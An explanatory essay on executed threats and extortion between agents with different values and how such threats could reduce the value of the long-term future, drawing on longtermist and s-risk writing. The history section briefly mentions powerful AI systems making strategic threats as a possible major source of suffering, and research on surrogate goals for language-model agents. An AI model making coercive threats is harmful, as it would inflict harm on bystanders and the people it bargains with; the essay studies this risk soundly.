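# Executed threats between agents with conflicting values and the value of the long-term future

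## What an executed threat is and how it could matter on a cosmic scale

An executed threat is a threat that its maker carries out, usually because the other side refused to give in. It can cause great harm that nobody wanted for its own sake, and some philosophers and researchers think such harm could greatly affect how good or bad the long-term future is. Tobias Baumann, who writes about risks of large-scale future suffering, begins with a much smaller case in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from him and threatens to press the button if he refuses.

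The encounter has three moves, which Baumann sets out in a companion post, *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice first decides whether to make a threat. Bob then gives in or refuses. If he refuses, Alice either carries out the threat or lets it drop. (Baumann sets aside the case in which Alice takes the money and presses the button anyway, which would cost her $500 for no return.)

| Ending | Alice has | Bob has | Together |
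|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Alice threatens and Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice lets it drop | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |

A payment only moves money from Bob to Alice, whereas pressing the button destroys $10,500. Both of them do worse in the last row than in any other. Pressing the button also gains Alice nothing, because Bob has already refused to pay the $1,000. If she decided again at that moment, considering only her own money, she would not press it. If Bob knew this, he could ignore her threat.

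So the threat works only if Alice has made a credible commitment, one that Bob has good reason to believe she will keep. If he is sure she will keep it, he is choosing between $9,000 and nothing, so he pays. The table leaves out what onlookers learn from his choice. Baumann points out that a target who gives in can lose far more than the sum demanded, because giving in encourages others to make similar threats.

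### Threat, extortion, trade and retaliation

In a threat, one party (the threatener) commits to do something that another party (the target) disvalues, and that the threatener would not otherwise do, unless the target makes a concession. Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain resources or compliance. Trade, by contrast, leaves both parties better off than in the baseline, where each acts as it would have if nobody had made a threat or an offer.

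Retaliation also harms the other party, and usually the retaliator too, but it is a response to an uncooperative or harmful act. Bob would be retaliating if he had a button that destroyed $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he pressed it if and only if she pressed hers. Baumann suggests that people tend to accept retaliation and condemn extortion because the prospect of retaliation can keep everyone cooperative, while the practice of extortion leaves most people worse off.

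All these definitions depend on the baseline, which is hard to specify. Compared with the ending in which Alice presses the button, Bob's payment leaves Alice $1,500 better off and Bob $9,000 better off, so it looks like a bargain that benefits both. But compared with the ending in which Alice never made a threat, Bob has lost $1,000. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains, the payoffs of extortion have the same structure as those of ordinary bargaining over gains from trade. Only a judgement about what would have happened otherwise distinguishes the two. Baumann suggests that this "default option" could be what each agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility, but regards the notion as vague.

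Laws that require people to help in an emergency illustrate this problem. By default, a complete egoist would walk past a drowning stranger. Relative to that default, a state that punishes the egoist for walking past is practising extortion, because it threatens harm to obtain time and effort that the egoist would not have given. Yet nearly everyone gains from such a law, because anyone might one day need rescue. Baumann notes that the arrangement can equally be seen as a trade, in which each person gives up the freedom to walk past in return for the prospect of rescue. He suggests that the important question may be whether a practice benefits or harms the average agent, compared with a world without it.

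Two parties can sincerely disagree about whether a proposal is an offer or a threat, so a policy of refusing all threats can't be applied until someone settles which proposals count as threats. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann notes that an automated mechanism that responds only to threats must likewise tell them apart from mutually beneficial trade, which he thinks is quite difficult.

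### Harm that the threatener does not want

Alice threatens Bob only to get the concession, not because she wants him to be poor. If he pays, she never presses the button and is glad to save the $500. Her motive is central to the subject because it means that great harm can occur even if nobody likes harm.

The same holds when the target cares about something other than money. Suppose Bob cares above all that no sentient being suffers, while Alice is indifferent to suffering and wants resources for a project of her own. She could commit to creating suffering unless he hands over part of what he controls. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, beings who had no part in the dispute will suffer. Neither of them values this outcome, but it can happen even if Alice is merely indifferent to suffering and not cruel.

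Unlike someone carrying out a threat, a sadist values the victim's suffering in itself and would cause it even if the victim gave up everything. The *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering, places retribution close to sadism. Suffering is part of the aim of retribution too, since many people feel that those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer beyond what rehabilitation or deterrence would require.

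Harm can also be a by-product, as when factory farmers tolerate animal suffering to produce cheap meat. The scale can still be enormous. According to the Center's guide, at least 10 billion land animals have been killed for meat every year since 1970, and the number had reached about 70 billion a year by 2020. But producers have no reason to prefer a method because it hurts, and they would switch to a painless one if it became cheaper.

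Like the sadist, a threatener does harm on purpose and chooses it because somebody hates it. But the threatener would be content if the harm never occurred, as the farmer would. A civilisation could therefore eliminate cruelty and find painless ways to produce everything it needs, yet still contain executed threats. It also means that the threatener and the target both have a reason to avoid executed threats, which is why researchers disagree so much about how common they would be.

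### Why the total value of the future comes in

Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future should be a moral priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk divides the case for it into two claims: that future beings could make up a large majority of all those with moral standing, and that people alive today can predictably improve their lives. The second claim is more contested. Critics reply that the distant effects of present actions are too uncertain to guide anyone, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Longtermists answer that some states of the world may last a very long time, and that people today may at least be able to make a better state more likely than a worse one.

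Anyone who accepts both claims has to compare very different projects, such as preventing human extinction and improving the institutions of a civilisation that survives. To do so, they need to estimate how much value the whole future might contain and what could reduce it. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilisation would on average achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would then gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%). Raising every surviving future to the best would gain 72% (80% of the missing 90%), which is 36 times as much.

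The numbers are illustrative, though MacAskill describes them as close to his own views. They show why a longtermist would care about threats even if threats didn't endanger survival. A civilisation might last for billions of years and grow very rich, but still lose much of its value because its members carried out threats against one another.

The loss depends partly on how value grows with resources. On linear values, each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. At large enough scales, it counts twice as many galaxies full of happy people as twice as good. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could eventually reach 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would therefore achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible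 value.

Values are satiable if limited resources can almost fully meet them. For example, someone might want a society much like today's, but abundant and free of its most glaring faults, and see little further gain in filling other galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such a society a common-sense utopia and picture it as confined to our solar system. In an example where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1, they give it 0.8 on views that place a limit on how good the future can be, and barely above 0 on a view without limits. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, because one solar system is a tiny part of what a civilisation could use.

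The distinction between linear and satiable values affects both the threatener and the target. A threatener with linear values always gains from another concession, while one with satiable values may already have nearly everything it wants. A target who disvalues suffering linearly considers a thousand times as much suffering to be a thousand times worse, however much there is already.

An executed threat need not involve suffering. In Baumann's example the loss is money, and someone who values wilderness could face a threat against it. But suffering dominates the literature, in part because moral views that disagree about what is good mostly agree that severe suffering is bad. The literature therefore uses the term s-risk, short for suffering risk. Althaus and Gloor defined s-risks in 2016 as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant"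 is relative to all the suffering one should expect in the future. An older definition required only that the suffering vastly exceed everything that has occurred on Earth so far. A civilisation spread across many galaxies could meet the older definition by devoting a tiny fraction of its resources to harm.

Researchers at the Center sort s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are by-products of agents pursuing other goals, as in factory farming. Natural s-risks arise without any agent's intervention, for example if wild animals suffer on many planets. Agential s-risks are caused intentionally by an intelligent being, and Baumann counts executed threats as an important form of them. They include suffering caused by a sadist, who wants it, and by a threatener, who causes it deliberately after failing to get something else. According to the Center's guide, the worst s-risks seem much less likely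 than human extinction. The case for attention to them therefore rests on how bad they would be and how few people work on them.

### A short history of the question

Cold War theorists studied threats long before anyone asked how threats might affect the value of the distant future. Tami Davis Biddle explains in *Coercion Theory* (2020) that the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote *Arms and Influence* (1966), saw coercive conflict as a violent form of communication through which each side conveys its intentions and the strength of its commitment.

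Daniel Ellsberg (1968) observed in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out is costly or even irrational. Alice's $500 is such a cost. RAND issued the paper in July 1968, but Ellsberg first delivered it in 1959 as the opening lecture of a series called "The Art of Coercion".

The longtermist version of the question is much newer. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld worked there in 2016 on an unpublished proposal for drawing threats away from what an agent really cares about, and Baumann wrote the first blog post on it in 2017. In further posts, Baumann discussed when extortion is feasible and what might discourage it. In December 2019, Jesse Clifton introduced the Center's research agenda on cooperation and conflict, which listed strategic threats by powerful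 AI systems, or by people using them, as possibly among the largest sources of expected future suffering. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes experiments that apply Oesterheld's proposal to agents built on language models.

In August 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill brought the subject to a wider longtermist readership with Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. The paper argues that even small risks of executed threats could cancel much of the benefit of bargaining between groups with different values. It calls public writing on threats "very limited", and its note on existing discussion cites only Clifton's introduction and Baumann's post on surrogate goals. The Center's list of articles on surrogate goals has six entries, four of them by Baumann.

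Part of the reason is deliberate restraint. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who say they have not looked into the issue in depth, write that people who study the topic hesitate to share their findings because merely learning about it can sometimes make threats more likely. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much unpublished work exists or whether it would change the overall assessment. The public arguments come from a few authors, mostly in blog posts and essays, and Baumann called his own framework for judging when threats are feasible only a small first step.

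## The optimistic view: few agents want harm, so the future should be good

Many longtermists expect the future to be good on balance if humanity survives. Their main argument is that many agents want good things for their own sake, while very few want bad things for their own sake. Future agents will also have much better technology for getting what they want. If the value of a world depends mostly on what powerful agents set out to produce, the future should contain much more good than bad.

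The argument needs only that agents put far more effort into producing good than into producing harm. It doesn't require most people to be kind, because someone who only wants to collect galaxies adds little good or harm.

The argument also does not assume that the present world is good on balance, which is hard to establish. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, modelled what would happen if a civilisation like today's spread through space with its farmed and wild animals. The total was positive when they weighted each being's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. They therefore also asked, more generally, what future agents will want and what they will be able to do about it.

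### Deliberate effort as the source of value

Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) is an early statement of the view. It begins with two pictures of a good future. In the first, people who want good lives for themselves bargain with one another and build a world that is good to live in. In the second, some people are altruistic and use their influence to make the world good. Efficient markets and effective governments matter most under the first picture, while what future people value and how much influence the altruists among them have matter more under the second.

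Christiano thinks that, judged by roughly linear values, altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to ensure that later generations are capable of happiness. They might leave most resources to machinery that feels nothing, or to minds that crave survival but enjoy nothing. An altruist would use the same resources to create happy lives directly.

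But altruists might not keep even 1%. Many people fear that competition will eventually eliminate empathy, leaving only agents who seek power for themselves. Christiano replies that evolution favours patience, not selfishness as such. An agent who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to survive and gather resources as one who wants to fill it with copies of itself. Patient investors end up richer, and people who care about the government of the next century will use their political influence to shape it, so preferences about one's own near future lose ground over time. Christiano believes the remaining long-term preferences are mostly altruistic, though he admits that his evidence comes mainly from academics and intellectuals.

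History has not worked this way so far. Christiano thinks this is because animals rarely plan far ahead and people cannot copy their values into their children. Charitable foundations have a similar problem because they need new staff, whose values gradually displace the founder's. Machine intelligence could remove this limit by letting each generation choose the values of the next. When a commenter asked whether people would manage this before their values drifted, Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition. He thought it more likely than not that people would handle the problem, but he was less than 90% confident.

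*Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's post published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that altruists might fail even if they had disproportionate influence. Its author sees no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future, because the outcome will depend on interactions among many factors, many of them still unknown. This uncertainty should lower confidence in Christiano's conclusion, but it doesn't by itself justify expecting a bad future.

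### Why few agents would aim at harm

If deliberate effort can produce enormous value, it can also produce enormous disvalue. Christiano says little in his post about agents who might aim at harm, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider them at length. They compare what future agents will want for the world with what people today would want after ideal reflection. The two sets of preferences could be parallel (they agree), anti-parallel (future agents value exactly what people today would disvalue), or orthogonal (each side is indifferent to what the other cares about).

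The range of possible preferences is vast, so agents whose values differ from ours are much more likely to want something unrelated than the exact opposite. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the standard example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It has no aversion to flourishing lives, just as people have no aversion to paperclips. It might destroy much that people value, but it would not use resources to create misery for its own sake.

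Some people want others to suffer, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that such preferences are in the minority and that societies restrain them. Most people would prefer all humans and animals to be happy if this required no sacrifice. If 5% of a society wanted to torment some powerless group and 95% opposed it, laws in many societies would keep the share who did so below 5%. Humans cause a great deal of suffering today, but on this account mostly out of indifference or laziness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that the balance of good and bad preferences is hard to quantify.

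Better technology makes this balance more important, because producing something on purpose is much more efficient than producing it as a by-product. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Only a fraction of that supports conscious experience, and only a fraction of conscious experience is intensely good or bad. A mind designed for happiness or misery might therefore produce orders of magnitude more of it, for the same resources, than a mind designed for work. If altruists devote far more resources to creating happiness than sadists devote to creating misery, that happiness could outweigh both the misery and the incidental suffering of minds that other agents build as tools.

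This leads Brauner and Grosse-Holz to expect the best futures to contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue. Agents in a good future would devote many resources to creating value, while selfish or indifferent agents in a bad one would spend most of theirs on things that are neither good nor bad. They judge that spreading through space would be good in expectation on a majority of views that give weight to welfare, though not an overwhelming majority. They think it could be bad on views that give much more weight to preventing disvalue than to creating value.

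### The assumption of 40 to 1

In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic ends as on anti-altruistic ones. They don't derive the figure from data, and they call the estimate a set of wild guesses. Even if the ratio is right, most resources could still go to ends that are neither altruistic nor anti-altruistic.

They use it to answer the narrow question of whether someone who cares only about reducing disvalue, and gives no weight to creating happiness, should want humanity to survive and spread. One reason to want this is that the universe might already contain disvalue that future altruists could relieve. The apparent reason against it is that more life means more suffering.

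Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings or things that people would care about after reflection. If it is, they assume that altruists would spend 25% of their resources on reducing the disvalue already there, which averages out to 5% of altruistic spending. For every 40 units that altruists spend, 2 would relieve existing disvalue, while anti-altruists would spend 1 unit creating more. If a unit is equally effective for both purposes, humanity would relieve twice as much disvalue as it deliberately created. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, because altruists might run out of disvalue to relieve.

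The answer depends heavily on the ratio:

| Altruistic to anti-altruistic spending | Disvalue relieved for each unit created |
|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 2 units |
| 20 to 1 | 1 unit |
| 10 to 1 | half a unit |

One reply is that we should grant a ratio of at most 10 to 1, which reverses the conclusion. The agents who spread most successfully will probably favour existence and growth, so their attempts to help others could create many new lives, some of them full of extreme suffering. The two sides disagree partly because Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what agents aim at, whereas the reply also counts against altruism the suffering that well-meaning agents would cause as a by-product. Neither ratio is based on measurement, so the comparison mainly shows how large the imbalance of motives would have to be for the optimistic view to hold.

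### The asymmetry argument and its critics

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill makes the simpler argument that "people sometimes produce good things just because the things are good" (quoted in Persson and Savulescu, *On the prospects of longtermism*, 2024), but rarely produce bad things just because they are bad. Even the worst atrocities have typically been means to other ends or by-products of pursuing them. Sadists, too, may have acted partly to keep power or signal status.

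MacAskill thinks the best possible future, which he calls eutopia, is much more likely than the worst, which he calls anti-eutopia, because it is easier to see why people would create a universe of long, flourishing lives than why anyone would fill one with misery. He takes this as some reason to think that the expected value of the future is positive. But he grants that the worst possible world is much worse than the best is good, because the worst experiences are worse than the best are good. The argument therefore works only if anti-eutopia is unlikely enough to offset how much worse it would be.

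Persson and Savulescu, two philosophers at Oxford, accept that few agents want harm, but not that the future should therefore be good. Even if eutopia is much more likely than anti-eutopia, a less extreme but still bad future might be the most likely outcome. They also argue that harming is much easier than benefiting, because a living body or an ecosystem works well only if many parts work together, and damage to one part can ruin the whole. A driver could kill or injure many people in a crowd on any day, but hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save that many. Technology has likewise produced weapons of mass destruction, but nothing that does a comparable amount of good. People who favour themselves and those close to them may therefore do enormous harm to others by mistake, as a by-product, or as a means to their own ends.

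This is a strong objection to inferring a good future from good motives alone. It is weaker against Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who allow for harmful by-products but expect deliberately created happiness to outweigh them. Most of Persson and Savulescu's examples involve present-day people and technology, while Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider a civilisation that can design minds. But such a civilisation could also do far more harm as a means to its ends, so better technology does not remove that part of the objection.

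### A newer argument from moral trade

Even if the asymmetry argument shows that the future will be better than nothing, it doesn't show that the future will be close to as good as it could be. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether it will be. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and they think most people are unlikely to come to share the right values and act on them. They place more hope in a minority with the right values bargaining with everyone else. This minority could be as small as one person in a million, which MacAskill notes would be about 8,000 people today.

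The minority's main tool would be moral trade, in which parties with different moral views make an exchange that each thinks improves the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Toby Ord's 2015 paper *Moral Trade* for the idea. In one of their examples, a person who cares a lot about littering agrees to start recycling if a person who cares a lot about recycling agrees to stop littering.

Trade can give a small group most of what it wants if others place little value on the same things. A multimillionaire with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth could buy most of the surviving Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait, because most of their owners would rather have the money. Similarly, a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well, if the majority had to give up little to do so.

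The largest gains come from dividing up the universe. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would then get a future close to the best it could imagine.

Suppose the utilitarians begin with a claim to 1% of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies. Without trade, they could build their ideal society in 200 million galaxies and achieve about 1% of the value they think possible. If the majority traded them all its claims outside the Milky Way for something it valued more, the utilitarians would achieve nearly 100%. The majority would lose almost nothing, because its values are satiable.

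### When the gains from trade are large or small

Groups with different moral views gain most from trade when they want different resources. Some may want planets suitable for life, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some may care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies. Groups may also differ in how soon they want benefits, or how willing they are to take a risk on a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly imagine these groups trading claims to resources that nobody has reached yet, before much of space is settled.

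Some groups could even share the same resources. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Each group might get nearly everything it wanted, even though it would see almost no value in the other's ideal society. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect superintelligent AI to make trade easier, by enabling contracts that nobody can break and finding good bargains with little effort.

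The gains are much smaller between groups with rival linear values. Suppose the majority also wants as many galaxies as possible, but for a purpose the utilitarians consider worthless. Every galaxy one group gains is then lost to the other. Unless the groups find a use that serves both purposes, the utilitarians can do little better than keep their original 1%. This is true even if the groups' values look similar. Two people who both care most about worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

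How much trade can achieve therefore depends on how common linear values become. Forethought observes that these values are very unusual today and that altruists are unusually likely to hold them. But as people grow richer, they may satisfy their other wants and turn to those that more resources can always serve. These linear wants can be selfish. For example, people might seek thousands of extra years of bliss or collect galaxies for their own sake.

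Today's billionaires are not especially generous, despite their great wealth. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists will be ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as in the whole population. Even then, if one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would make up only 1% of people with such preferences.

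If people bargained now, many would be content with goods that they value highly but need only in limited amounts. Once they are very rich, they will already have those goods, so a minority would find it harder to buy their remaining claims. Trade could also fail if power became so concentrated that nobody with the right values had any, or if a majority banned the things that a minority valued most.

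### How MacAskill's estimate changed

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued that we should expect a positive future, but he put its expected value, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* persuaded him to raise the estimate to nearly 10%. After analysing them in more depth, he lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), MacAskill writes that the chance of a minority reaching the right values and then trading is enough to make the expected value "comfortably above 1%". He sets s-risks aside, which he calls a big caveat. His percentages are best guesses and aren't calculated from a model.

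Christiano made a similar guess in 2013. He expected that, if bargaining succeeded, a future shaped by humanity's combined long-term interests would be, by his own values, perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by those values. Both writers therefore expect a future far better than extinction but well short of the best possible.

### The premise about deliberate harm

These arguments also have to assume that the amount of deliberate harm follows from how many agents want harm and what resources they control. Without that assumption, the rarity of sadists doesn't show that deliberate harm will be rare. For example, the 40 to 1 ratio includes what agents spend pursuing anti-altruistic preferences, but not any harm that indifferent agents choose to do for other reasons.

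Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise such reasons. They list strategy, alongside altruism and sadism, as a motive for creating minds designed for extreme happiness or suffering, and in a footnote they mention blackmail between altruistic and indifferent agents. But they set the possibility aside in one sentence, arguing that uncooperative acts are bad for everyone and so should involve few resources.

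MacAskill observes that atrocities are typically means or by-products. This supports the claim that people rarely want harm for its own sake, but harm chosen as a means is still deliberate and can be just as large. The case for moral trade also relies on indifference being harmless. If a majority doesn't care about digital minds, a concerned minority can pay it to treat those minds well. But an indifferent agent could also threaten to mistreat them unless the minority pays.

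## Why threats may undo the optimistic argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse list threats as one of three big challenges to their hope that groups with different values will bargain their way to a very good future. Even a group that is otherwise indifferent could change its own values, or bind itself in some other way, so that it will produce things other groups regard as bad unless they hand over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if nobody prevents such threats, the future could easily lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing.

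Researchers concerned with s-risks reached a similar view some years earlier by asking what could lead anyone to create suffering on a vast scale, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what could spoil a promising future. Clifton's agenda points to threats, and Baumann's *Research priorities for preventing threats* counts them among the most plausible ways for s-risks to come about. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann describes threats of retaliation, which can arise as a conflict escalates, as comparably worrying to extortion.

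### Alice, Bob and the animals

Forethought gives an example in which Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care about it at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for something he considers worthless.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration, since the essay gives none. Suppose Alice and Bob each control 100 units of resources. By Bob's values, each unit he spends on his own projects adds one unit of value, and each unit Alice spends on mistreating animals removes ten. Bob is indifferent to her other projects. Alice demands 20 units from him and commits to spending 5 on mistreating animals if he refuses.

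| Outcome | Resources for Alice's own projects | Value of the world to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 100 | 100 |
| Bob gives in | 120 | 80 |
| Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat | 95 | 50 |

Bob does worse in both of the lower rows than in the top one. To keep his resources, he has to risk harm to the animals he wants to protect. Forethought notes that whatever Bob chooses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

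The same payment could be part of a beneficial trade. If Alice already ran cruel farms because they were cheap, Bob could pay her to switch to humane ones, and both would gain. But once people like Bob are known to pay for good treatment, indifferent agents have a reason to threaten mistreatment they would otherwise have had no interest in.

It is unclear whether better technology for making agreements would help. The unbreakable contracts that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for would make trade easier, but they could also make Alice's threat credible. Forethought observes that after a trade, both sides can agree that the commitments behind it did no harm. But a threat may leave at least one side wishing that nobody had been able to make the commitment, even if both accepted the terms.

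### Why a count of goals no longer predicts the outcome

A count of the agents who want to cause harm wouldn't include Alice. She doesn't want to hurt animals and would rather keep her 5 units.

This matters because indifferent agents may control most resources. Suppose that, of every 1,000 units of resources, altruists control 40 and sadists control 1, matching Brauner and Grosse-Holz's ratio, while indifferent agents control the other 959. Judging by goals alone, we would expect 1 unit of deliberate harm. But if, for illustration, the indifferent agents spent 1% of their resources on carrying out threats against the altruists, they would add almost 10 more. The ratio of altruistic spending to deliberate harm would fall from 40 to 1 to less than 4 to 1, and removing every sadist would barely improve it.

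Counting goals also means counting each additional altruist as a gain. This is reasonable without threats, because one more person who cares about animals means a little more effort to protect them. But Bob's concern for animals also gives Alice a reason to threaten them. If he cared about wilderness instead, she would threaten to destroy wilderness and leave the animals alone.

Altruists may also be more vulnerable to threats than other people. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann expects extortionists to choose the target they judge most vulnerable. Someone with unusual values is at particular risk because most onlookers won't mind if a threatener attacks what that person cares about. If many powerful agents shared Bob's concern for animals, they might join him in retaliating against Alice. Baumann sees this as a weak argument for spreading one's values, but he is not sure it outweighs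 the drawback that extortionists become more likely to target those values instead of somebody else's.

None of this shows that threats would cause more harm than altruists do good. If agents almost never carried out threats, the optimistic count could still be roughly right about deliberate harm. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill writes that he expects the creation of bad things to be less common than missed opportunities to create good ones. That expectation can hold only if executed threats are fairly rare. Partly because of this expectation, and partly because s-risks are hard to reduce, he suspects that work on making good futures better should usually take priority over work on s-risks, though he is far from certain.

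A reader of the summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse asked whether blackmail would still be bad in expectation if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. The reader suggested that as people become more intelligent, they should become better at judging how confident to be in their moral views. But Alice may know that mistreating animals is wrong and not care. Better moral knowledge could even make executed threats worse. A threatener threatens to create what the target hates, so if targets came to hate only what is truly bad, threateners would have more reason to create it.

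Moral knowledge would solve the problem if it also changed what people wanted. Forethought thinks this is unlikely to happen widely enough. People might avoid learning moral facts that would motivate them to act against their own interests, or they might learn moral facts and not be motivated by them.

### Harm, surrendered resources and the cost of defence

The most obvious loss is the harm done when someone carries out a threat. Many moral views give bad things more weight than good things, and some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than any good that would make up for them. Forethought therefore argues that even a small risk of executed threats could greatly reduce the expected value of the future. It calculates that if bad things weigh 100 times as much as good things, spending 1% of resources on the worst threats would make the future's overall value negative.

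People also lose resources when they give in to threats. These resources still exist, so whether the world as a whole is worse depends on how the threatener uses them. But a target with linear values loses value in proportion to the resources that go to uses it considers worthless. Baumann adds that extortion could make a malicious agent more powerful.

This loss may fall most heavily on scrupulous people. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that those who hold the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others. If so, they would sometimes give in to threats but gain little or nothing by making them. They may also find it especially hard to refuse, because refusing endangers the beings they most want to protect. A group that gave up a tenth of its remaining resources on 20 occasions would end up with about 12% of what it started with, even if no threat was ever carried out. It would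 then have less to offer in later bargains, which is a serious problem if reaching a near-best future depends on a small minority being able to trade.

A scrupulous group can refuse to give in to threats as firmly as it refuses to make them. If threateners learn to leave it alone, the group keeps its resources without compromising its principles. If they don't, its refusals lead to executed threats instead of surrendered resources. A world with few executed threats could therefore be one where threats have disappeared or one where their targets nearly always give in.

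Finally, people may devote a great deal of their resources to defence. Baumann observes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that much of the contest takes place before anyone makes a threat, because people who expect to be targets start preparing early. They might form alliances, prepare counterthreats, or hold their wealth in forms that are useless to a threatener, such as knowledge instead of money. All of these defences have drawbacks. Knowledge is less flexible than money, which its owner can use for almost anything, and preparing a counterthreat can look just like preparing to threaten others. A willingness to use counterthreats can also escalate a conflict until both sides are much worse off.

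Potential targets also have reason to hide what they care about. Baumann makes this point about an agent that has adopted an artificial goal to draw threats towards that goal, but it applies equally to an agent's real goals. Moral trade requires agents to reveal what they care about, because nobody can offer Bob better treatment of animals in exchange for something else without knowing that he wants it. Fear of threats could therefore prevent good bargains even if no one ever made a threat.

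Most people would benefit from general measures against threats, at least while they are unsure whether they will be threateners or targets. But everyone can hope that others will do the work. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann expects the most vulnerable agents to contribute the most because they have the most to gain. They would then provide much of the protection that everyone else enjoys.

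### Why threatening harm gives more leverage than withholding good

Alice could instead threaten to destroy something that Bob values, or to stop doing something that he likes. Forethought finds these threats less concerning because, for the same sacrifice, threateners can generally exert more pressure by threatening a specific harm than by threatening to destroy, or not to produce, an equivalent amount of good.

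In the example above, Alice could spend 5 units on mistreating animals and remove 50 units of value from Bob's point of view. If she had instead planned to give those 5 units to his projects and then withheld them, he would lose only 5 units of value. If she had never planned to help him, she would have nothing to withhold, and offering to help for a fee would be ordinary trade. She can withhold only as much good as she would otherwise have done, but the harm she can do is limited only by her resources.

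The size of this advantage depends on the harm ratio *k*, which is the disvalue a unit of resources creates when spent on harm divided by the value it creates when spent as well as possible. In the example, *k* is 10. If *k* were 1, Alice could exert as much pressure by withholding 5 units of help as by spending 5 units on harm. But many people's values are satiable, so they may lose little from missing one more benefit and much more from something terrible.

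In a forum discussion of his and MacAskill's summary, Moorhouse wrote that if reasonable views allow for diminishing returns to good things, they will be more sensitive to bad ones. He thought the expected amount of bad could grow with the number of actors sharing power, much as the expected amount of good does, because there may be particular ways to create a lot of disvalue. A world with many independent groups is more likely to include one with the right values and offers more trading partners, but it also contains more potential threateners.

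Threats to withhold benefits could still be common, even if they are weaker. Forethought notes that the law today typically offers far fewer remedies against threats to withhold a large benefit than against threats of harm.

### One power or several

If threats require at least two powers, one way to prevent them is to have a single power. A forum commenter, OscarD, made a similar argument in March 2026 in response to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a post about agreements on the world after artificial general intelligence. The post suggested that keeping two alternative systems might allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade. OscarD worried more about war, threats and a wasteful race to use up cosmic resources, and preferred that the United States and China jointly produce a single superintelligence aligned to "the good".

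A single system could prevent threats between rival states, but it would also concentrate power and make the future depend on one attempt to identify the right values. A legal system shared by several powers might not work either, since Forethought questions whether a system that reliably prevented threats would be stable and acceptable to all sides.

Carl Shulman, who writes about advanced AI and the long-term future, was more optimistic in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). He argued that the most valuable worlds are those in which better reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth reliably lead people to get things right, so protecting those worlds matters more than making small improvements to fragile ones. He wasn't discussing threats, but his argument could extend to them. If people who bargain well avoid carrying out threats, threats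 may ruin only worlds that would have gone badly anyway.

This would be a good reason to worry less about threats if the worst that executed threats could do was reduce the value of the future to nearly zero. But it is less convincing if they could make the future extremely bad, because preventing such a future could matter as much as securing a great one.

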